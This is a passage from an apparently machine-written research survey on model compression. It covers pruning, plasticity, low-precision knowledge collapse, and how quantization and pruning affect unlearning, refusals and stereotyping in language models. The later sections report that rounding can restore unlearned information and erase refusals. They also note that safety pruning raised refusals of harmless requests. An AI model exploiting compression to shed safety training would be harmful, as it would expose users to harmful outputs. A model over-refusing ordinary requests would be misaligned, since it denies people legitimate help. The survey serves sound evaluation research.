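where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients. Take gradients of (1, −2) and (1, 2) for two shared weights. Their product is −3, so with a step size of 0.1, improving on A raises B's loss by 0.3. If pruning removes the second weight, the product becomes 1 and the same step lowers B's loss by 0.1. Removing the first weight instead would make the conflict worse, so pruning doesn't have to help. In the games they examined, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found much weaker correlations between gradients in the pruned networks, along with fewer dormant units and a higher effective rank.

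Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in agents that learn several tasks at once. They compared gradual pruning with sparse evolutionary training, which keeps the number of connections fixed but repeatedly replaces some of them, and with a method that resets dormant units. These are the scores on five small grid-world tasks, where 1 is the maximum reward:

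| Network design | Unpruned | Gradual pruning | Evolving connections | Resetting dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Experts trained to differ | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Gradual pruning helped the shared network most and made almost no difference to the design that already keeps its experts distinct. On ten robot-control tasks, pruning only the part of the agent that chooses actions raised the success rate from 73% to 81%. Pruning both that part and the part that evaluates actions gave 75%.

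Todorov and colleagues describe the link between plasticity and performance as a correlation. A causal claim would be premature, because signs of plasticity and scores did not always improve together in their results. Layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal signals, nearly eliminated dormant units but cut the shared network's score to 0.33. A method for reducing conflicts between gradients improved scores but barely changed the signs of plasticity, and it gave no further gain when combined with pruning. Neither study pruned a finished agent and then gave it an unfamiliar game, which would test adaptability more directly.

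### Reusing pruned capacity for new tasks

Pruning can also make room for later learning if the developer keeps the emptied units. Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, train a network on one task with a penalty that encourages small weights, then mark the units with low average activity as free. They then zero every connection that runs from a free unit to a unit in use. If a unit in use computes 2x + 0 × u, where u comes from a free unit, changing u doesn't alter the result. Training on the next task can therefore change the free units without affecting the units in use. The free units can still take input from the units in use, so the new task can build on features the network already has.

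Each round uses up some of the free units. To leave enough for later tasks, Golkar and colleagues accept a small loss of accuracy on the current one, usually between 0.05% and 2%, which they call graceful forgetting. After that, accuracy on the old task doesn't fall any further. Once the free units run out, the network can learn a new task only by training a new output layer. This kind of pruning preserves plasticity because the free units stay in the network. Deleting them to save memory removes that spare capacity.

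### Retraining after pruning

Language models are usually pruned after training, and then people try to repair them. Light repairs recover only part of the loss. According to *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025), removing half the weights of one language model with Wanda lowered its average on seven question-answering tests from 64.2% to 56.9%. The best of three repairs raised it to 59.2%, recovering about a third of the loss. That repair raised accuracy on hard science questions from 40.3% to 45.4% but lowered it on yes-or-no questions from 75.8% to 73.2%.

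How much returns depends heavily on the ability. Dhoka and colleagues, who removed 12.5–25% of the layers from four small models, retrained them on answers that the original models had written. These are the shares of the original scores that the models kept:

| Model | Function calling: pruned | After 1M tokens | After 4.48M tokens | Maths: pruned | After 1M tokens | After 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
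| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Function calling probably recovered quickly because much of the damage was to the format of the calls. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's attempts at a function call, and none of Qwen's, could be read as one. Maths recovered slowly but was still improving when training ended. In SmolLM2, the extra training improved maths but worsened function calling. The maths training problems came from the same collection as the test problems, so recovery on other kinds of maths may be worse.

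Slow recovery can be mistaken for permanent loss. Dhoka and colleagues fitted curves to short trial runs of up to 300,000 tokens, which implied that Qwen would never regain more than 10% of its original maths score, and SmolLM2 no more than 4%. With longer training, Qwen reached 29% and SmolLM2 reached 34%.

Larger models show the same gap between abilities. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models. After retraining, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model kept 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, a figure inflated by lucky guesses, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. To make recovery as easy as they could, they then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own practice problems. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%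 before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Far more data may not be enough either. Minitron-Depth, the Llama model that kept its exam score but lost most of its maths ability when half its layers were removed, was distilled on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, but it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. They call this result suggestive because the model differs from their own in several ways, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

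These models may lose some of the computation itself. Removing a single middle layer from Llama reduced its accuracy on arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though the test scored only the first token of the answer. A model with fewer layers has fewer steps for such a calculation, so it might perform worse than the original even if it learned as readily.

### Pruned models against fresh ones

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made the comparison that helps to separate size from rigidity. They trained a model with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights and retrained it on another 50 billion. They also trained fresh networks of the pruned shape, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. These are average accuracies on eight tests:

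| What pruning removed | Fresh, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion | Fresh, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-Depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Units (Minitron-Width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Units (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Units and attention heads (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Two weights in every four (Wanda) | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

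After the same 50 billion tokens of training, every pruned model was ahead of its counterpart trained from scratch. The inherited weights therefore helped the models relearn, whereas rigidity would have hindered them. The lead narrowed with longer retraining and nearly vanished when the researchers removed about 81% of the weights, leaving the two models roughly level.

Xu and colleagues conclude that fresh networks trained on all 250 billion tokens catch up with networks that went through structured pruning, but not with those that had individual weights removed. Their averages only partly support this, since the models pruned with two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, stayed slightly ahead. The eight tests cover common sense, science and yes-or-no questions, but not the multi-step maths that recovered worst in the other studies. Nobody has shown whether a fresh network with as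 few layers as a pruned one would do any better at this kind of maths.

Relearning old abilities also differs from learning something new. *PLATE* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-3B on Middle English after structured pruning of 20% or 30%. Perplexity on the new text fell by about 47–55%, so both versions could still learn. The 30% version lost more of its performance on ordinary English during this training. An uncompressed model might still have learned faster.

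### Whether small weights are irreplaceable

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim of permanent damage. They argue that the small weights removed by magnitude pruning hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks, and that later training can't restore that knowledge.

Some of their evidence on difficulty isn't corrected for lucky guesses. In one test they made questions harder by offering four options instead of two, and measured the drop in accuracy after pruning as a share of the original score. Suppose pruning halved a model's above-chance ability in both versions. Its score might fall from 75% to 62.5% with two options, a drop of 17%, but from 60% to 42.5% with four, a drop of 29%. Guessing can't explain all of their results, because other tests varied the amount of training data or the help given in the prompt.

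Their test of permanence is more informative. Using RoBERTa, an older language model, Yin and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning:

- training all the weights;
- freezing the small weights at their original values and training the rest;
- pruning the small weights and training the rest;
- pruning the small weights, then letting them grow back during training.

The two versions that kept the weights' original values did better than the two that pruned them. Freezing 90% of the weights did not hurt performance on easier tasks, nor did freezing up to 70% on harder ones. So keeping the original values mattered more than being free to change them, and letting pruned weights grow back did not make up for losing those values.

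That doesn't prove the damage is irreversible. Fine-tuning uses far less text than the original training, and new parts of a trained network learn slowly. In Lillo and Cheney's image classifiers, newly added units were as active as established ones but received only a fraction as much gradient. Regrown weights might be at a similar disadvantage. No one seems to have repeated the regrowth test on a modern language model. The closest recent evidence is from Xu and colleagues, who found an advantage for models that keep individual weights from the original. This supports the idea that the original values matter, but gives little indication of whether enough training could replace the missing ones.

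### Knowledge collapse in low-precision training

Training at low precision raises a different worry, that a network might learn facts and then lose them before training ends. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as an employer and a birth date, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. They measured knowledge capacity as roughly

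$$R=\frac{\text{bits needed to state the facts}-\text{bits still needed given the model}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

A birth year drawn from 200 possibilities takes 7.6 bits to state, so a model that always predicts it correctly has learned 7.6 bits about that person. The text held more information than any of the models could store. The table gives the capacity of low-precision models as a share of a same-size 16-bit model's capacity. In the ternary models, most weights can take only three values: negative, zero or positive.

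| Nominal size | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Ternary | Perplexity of ternary model, relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 98% | 89% | 66% | 36% | 1.39 times |
| 10 million | 94% | 69% | 47% | 24% | 1.41 times |
| 25 million | 93% | 58% | 32% | 9% | 1.58 times |
| 50 million | 75% | 32% | 50% | 6% | 2.88 times |

The larger ternary models' capacity rose, peaked and then collapsed. The cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The standard schedule lowers this rate gradually, and models with 25 million weights became unstable when it stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0002. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar took healthy models and held the learning rate in that range, all eight runs collapsed.

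They then returned three collapsed models to a safe learning rate and showed them every fact another 250 times. The models' capacity averaged 0.13–0.16 bits per weight, compared with about 0.35 before the collapse. A fresh model reached 0.27 with the same training. By this measure, the collapsed models learned less well than the fresh one, which is consistent with a loss of plasticity.

The details make that reading less certain. Nearly all the increase in prediction loss came from one item, the birth month, which even the 16-bit models predicted no better than chance. Because these predictions kept being wrong, training kept changing the weights for the month names in the output layer, which turns internal states into scores for each token. In one run, the largest month score grew from 431 to 11,879. The model became extremely confident in its month predictions, though they were still right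 only as often as chance.

A few such predictions can wipe out the measured capacity. Guessing evenly among 12 months gives a loss of 3.6 bits. If the model gives the correct month a probability of one in a million, the loss is 20 bits, and the extra 16 offset as much correct knowledge about the same person. In collapsed models, predictions for the other attributes were essentially unchanged. A second estimate of capacity showed no drop, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost. The models may likewise have failed to recover because the output layer stayed overconfident, rather than because the network could no longer learn facts.

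Changing the biographies confirmed the role of the unpredictable item. These are the final capacities of ternary models with 25 million weights, in two runs each:

| Change to the biographies | Final capacity, bits per weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12, 0.16 |
| Birth month removed | 0.37, 0.39 |
| Month made predictable from the first name | 0.38, 0.39 |
| Month given 200 possible values instead of 12 | 0.40, 0.39 |
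| Birth date replaced by a random tag with 12 values | 0.13, 0.13 |

Two changes to the training also worked. The first kept the learning rate high for 90% of the run and then lowered it quickly, which cut the time in the dangerous range about tenfold. With this schedule, ternary models kept about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity at every size from 10 to 50 million weights. The second lowered the output layer's learning rate tenfold. When the researchers made this change only after a model had already trained, it protected two models for the length of the test, but a third showed signs of approaching collapse.

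The failure doesn't seem to require low precision, since one of three 16-bit models with 50 million weights failed in a similar way. It is also unclear whether ordinary text contains items that would trigger the failure. Commercial models may avoid the problem anyway. Kimi K3, for instance, began low-precision training only at the fine-tuning stage, after most of its learning was done.

### Where the worry about rigidity holds

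The strongest evidence for rigidity comes from language models that lose whole layers and then get modest retraining, because their multi-step maths stays well below its original level. But having too few layers could explain this deficit even if the models can still learn as well as before. Results from pruning during training are evidence against rigidity, at least in reinforcement learning. Of the models covered here, only the collapsed low-precision ones clearly learned less than a fresh network, and their problem looks more like runaway confidence in one kind of answer than a general inability to learn.

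## Safety training and social bias after compression

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes after it has learned most of what it knows. This late training uses far less data than the first stage and often changes the weights only slightly. If compression destroys small changes first, a model could lose these habits while keeping its knowledge and fluency. The drop in "unknown" answers at 3 bits may be an example of this.

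### Whether rounding undoes late training

Suppose safety training moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. On a grid with a step of 0.129, both values round to 0.257, so quantizing the model erases the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) used this argument to explain why 4-bit rounding can reverse unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop producing particular information. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), quantization can bring back up to 83% of the removed information.

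However, a weight's rounded value changes whenever the weight crosses the boundary between two grid points, even if it moves much less than a full step. A weight that moves from 0.32 to 0.33 crosses the boundary at 0.321, so its rounded value jumps from 0.257 to 0.386. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a move of 0.01 crosses one about 8% of the time, and each crossing changes the rounded weight by about 13 times the original move. The average change is therefore still 0.01. Rounding turns a small shift in every weight into a large shift in a few, which adds noise but doesn't simply return the model to its earlier state.

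Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave some copies of the model a preference for pandas by training them on number sequences, written by another copy with instructions to prefer pandas. Other copies learned the same preference from text about pandas. The researchers then rounded all of them to 4 bits with two methods that need no calibration text, HQQ and NF4, and asked for the model's favourite animal. These are the probabilities of the answer "panda":

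| Version | No panda training | Learned from number sequences | Learned from text about pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17% | 53–56% | 51% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 17% | 61–67% | 50–52% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18% | 28–30% | 51–53% |

In the models trained on number sequences, both methods preserved over 99% of the change in the weights, measured along its original direction. Their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%, but one method strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it. When Masud and Shefa shuffled the HQQ errors within small groups of weights, the preference varied from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

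The last column counts against the idea that rounding mainly erases small changes. Training on text about pandas had changed the weights less, but the resulting preference was more stable. This experiment tested only one harmless preference in one model, so it can't show how rounding would affect refusals.

Rounding can erase late training more directly if the weights were already on a grid when that training began. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to write in a distinctive style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Rounding to 8 bits cut the score to 1.081, while general ability held steady. DeepSeek had released the original weights in an 8-bit format, and the researchers converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning. Many weights may therefore have started on or near a point of the new grid, so that rounding returned them to it if fine-tuning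 had moved them only slightly. When the researchers chose the grid that minimised rounding error, the style score fell as low as 0.260, perhaps because that grid was close to the original one.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to choose a grid that preserves the direction in which fine-tuning moved each weight. This raised the style score to 1.761. The general score was 1.438, the same as before rounding but slightly below the 1.501 that ordinary rounding gave with the same type of grid. The method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, and they didn't test it on safety.

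Other evidence suggests that late training is fragile in general. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that random noise in the weights or activations of Llama-3-8B also made its output less safe, even though random noise, unlike rounding, does not pull weights back to a grid. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes failed unlearning to a sharply curved loss, which small disturbances can increase substantially. But the size of the changes probably matters too. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that unlearning updates are typically smaller than a 4-bit step. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in selected layers, so more of the edited weights still differ from the originals after 4-bit rounding.

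### Refusals after quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a model that still writes well after quantization is also still safe, using six models of up to 7 billion weights. The study compared text quality, measured mainly by similarity to reference answers, with the share of harmful requests each model refused. Most of the quantized versions used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

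In 10 of the 45 quantized versions, quality held up but refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points:

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
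| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The three 4-bit formats gave very different results, so the number of bits clearly isn't the only influence. Some of the difference may come from software rather than rounding, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran on different software from the GGUF ones. In the worst case, a 1-billion-weight Llama model rounded with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, but a change in how the software formats prompts could affect both scores.

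The scoring method also affects the measured refusal rate. For one version, the rate differed by 65 points between software that looked for set phrases and an AI judge that read the answers. A second AI judge confirmed all ten of the hidden losses, so they don't depend on one judge's standards.

The internal direction associated with refusing was almost unchanged in every quantized version Kadadekar examined, so it didn't reveal which versions had lost refusals. The wording of refusals was more useful, because versions that refused less tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. A screening score based on such signs flagged all ten hidden losses and rated 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. But Kadadekar fitted the score to these same versions, so it may work less well on others.

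*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives a clearer comparison of mild and aggressive compression. It tests the effect of rounding the cache, a model's running record of the text so far, without changing the weights. Depending on the model, 1–10% of original refusals turned into compliance at 8 bits, 0.4–20% at 4 bits and 50–96% at 2 bits. The overall refusal rate can hide these losses. At 4 bits, Mixtral complied with 15.8% of the requests it had originally refused, yet its refusal rate rose from 37.5% to 38.4% because it also refused some requests it had previously answered.

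Aggressive compression doesn't always reduce refusals. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to as little as 1.1 bits per weight on average. All the quantized versions refused about 98% of directly harmful requests, although accuracy on exam questions fell from 95.2% to 87.7% in the smallest. A model can also be less compressed than its label suggests. The version labelled 2-bit used an average of 2.8 bits per weight because some parts had higher precision.

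Wee and colleagues try to protect safety training by changing what quantization aims for. Before rounding, their method adjusts the scaling and rotation of each layer's numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{q}})-0.75\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{q}})$$

Here $p_{\text{q}}$ is the quantized model's next-token distribution, $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is the safety-trained original's, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is that of the model before fine-tuning. The first term pulls $p_{\text{q}}$ towards $p_{\text{tuned}}$, using the 500 tokens with the highest probability under $p_{\text{tuned}}$. The second pushes $p_{\text{q}}$ away from $p_{\text{base}}$, using the 500 tokens on which $p_{\text{tuned}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ differ most.

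With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the method scored as follows against the best alternative tested:

| Model | Safety score: original | Best alternative | Contrastive method | Perplexity, alternative → contrastive | General accuracy, alternative → contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 8.29 → 8.41 | 65.3% → 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 7.28 → 7.56 | 60.2% → 59.1% |
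| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 8.18 → 8.23 | 67.0% → 66.4% |

The method recovered about half of the lost safety score in Llama 3.1 but only a tenth in Qwen2. It slightly raised perplexity, and on Llama 2 it took 26 minutes instead of 22. The safety score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

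### Bias in quantized models

Rounding changes many individual answers to questions about social groups without making models more biased overall. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models, five versions of each of ten models, with their originals on 13 sets of bias tests. On one test of conversations, 21% of answers changed between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Increases and decreases in bias were about equally common.

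As with other kinds of churn, answers were much more likely to change when the original model was uncertain about them. Across the tests, uncertain answers generally changed 10–20% of the time, and confident ones mostly less than 2%. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before rounding them, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is at least part of the cause.

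These changes don't necessarily mean that models lost the ability to withhold judgement. On BBQ, the benchmark behind the earlier "unknown" results, Hua and colleagues' scoring method gave the "unknown" option almost no probability even before quantization, so most of the changed answers must have switched from one person in the passage to the other. In two of the free-form tests, the automatic judge was also wrong about half the time when it reported a change in bias, so the true number of changes is probably lower.

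These models showed no consistent pattern of which groups fared worse, unlike the pruned image classifiers that made more errors on older people. Across all models, biased answers about men rose by 1.6% and those about short people fell by 1.1%. The largest rise was 18.6%, for men in a version of the smallest Qwen model, and the largest fall was 14.1%, for short people in a version of the largest Qwen model. With so many groups and models, some extreme results will occur by chance.

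The simplest remedy is to compress less. Only about 2% of the overall bias measures changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9–13% at 4 bits, though 8-bit weights take roughly twice the memory. Choosing a larger model didn't reliably help, at least among models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

Open-ended questions may reveal bias that multiple-choice tests miss. Ferrara put such questions to Qwen3.6-27B in eight languages. An independent AI judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the 4-bit version and 26.6% from the 1-bit version. A smaller judge from the Qwen family reported 4.2% and 7.8%. Ferrara treats this near doubling as provisional because the independent judge found little change. The results are better evidence that standard tests miss stereotypes than that compression creates them. Letting the models reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen but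 made no difference in Gemma.

### Bias in pruned models

The evidence that pruning can increase stereotyping is stronger, but it comes mainly from one model. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal used the same BBQ questions as in their quantization study, where "unknown" is always correct. They pruned three models by three methods at four levels of sparsity and collected about 2.4 million answers. These are the results with Wanda:

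| Model | Stereotyped answers: original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's stereotyped answers nearly doubled while its perplexity hardly rose. The other two models gave about as many stereotyped answers as before, although their perplexity rose far more. Random guessing among three options would give 33% stereotyped answers, so Mistral, at 51.9%, was leaning towards stereotypes.

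At 70% sparsity, Gemma's answers were almost exactly what guessing would produce, with 33.2% stereotyped and 33.7% "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal emphasise that, after pruning, Gemma gave at least one stereotyped answer to 59% of the questions on which it had given none before. But they asked each question five times, and a model guessing at random each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of them. The 59% therefore shows that Gemma stopped withholding judgement, not that it became prejudiced.

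The paper suggests that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for ordinary text and discards those that hold safety training. That would fit how Wanda scores weights, but the study didn't test which weights hold the training or explain why Gemma and Phi were unaffected at 50%. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, also raised Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers, to about 41%. Pruning had no practical benefit here because the models took up just as much storage and ran no faster on the Apple hardware used in the tests.

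Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, tried to prevent such changes by altering SparseGPT's estimate of which weights matter. Their calibration text consists of paired sentences that are the same except for the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, the new Hessian is

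$$H=X_0X_0^{\top}+X_1X_1^{\top}+2\,(X_0-X_1)(X_0-X_1)^{\top}$$

The last term makes a weight more costly to delete if deleting it would change how differently the layer responds to the two sentences. The researchers tested the result on UnQover, a set of questions where the correct answer is always "not stated", and on the MMLU exam questions:

| Model and pruning | Correct on UnQover: original | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT | MMLU, SparseGPT → Debias-SparseGPT |
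|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one weight in four | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 59.1% → 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one in four | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 67.4% → 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two in four | 73.2% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 50.4% → 48.2% |
| The same, with chat text added to calibration | 73.2% | 42.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% → 54.2% |

With one weight in four removed, Llama's perplexity was almost the same with this method (8.19) as with SparseGPT (8.17). With two in four removed, the method did worse than SparseGPT on both tests until the researchers added ordinary conversations to the calibration text. Even then, the model withheld judgement far less often than the original.

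Llama's large gain is harder to interpret, because the new term is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour, yet the pruned model gave twice as many correct answers as the original. As with the BBQ questions, the pruned model may simply have become more likely to decline to answer.

Ordinary pruning can also make a model withhold judgement more often. SparseGPT at 50% unstructured sparsity raised Qwen's UnQover score from 73.2% to 78.4% but lowered its BBQ score from 86.3% to 82.5%, so the direction of the change can depend on the test as well as the model.

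### When pruning makes a model safer

Compression can improve a safety score by making a model less capable. Ferrara cites an earlier study in which aggressive quantization lowered toxicity but slightly increased stereotyping. Proskurina and colleagues cite similar results on toxicity for pruning. A plausible reason is that the model becomes less fluent, and a garbled reply is less likely to contain intelligible insults or harmful instructions.

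*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The researchers removed 3% of Mistral-7B's weights, targeting those they associated with unsafe answers. When they did this in a single uniform step, unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 11.2%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10.

A more careful version of the method, which removed weights in stages, worked much better. It cut unsafe answers to 1.2% and lowered helpfulness only to 7.13. Pruning can therefore make a model safer without destroying its general ability. The main drawback was that the model refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%. In a 12-billion-weight model, unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3%, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7% to 25.3%, and helpfulness fell from 8.78 to 7.67.
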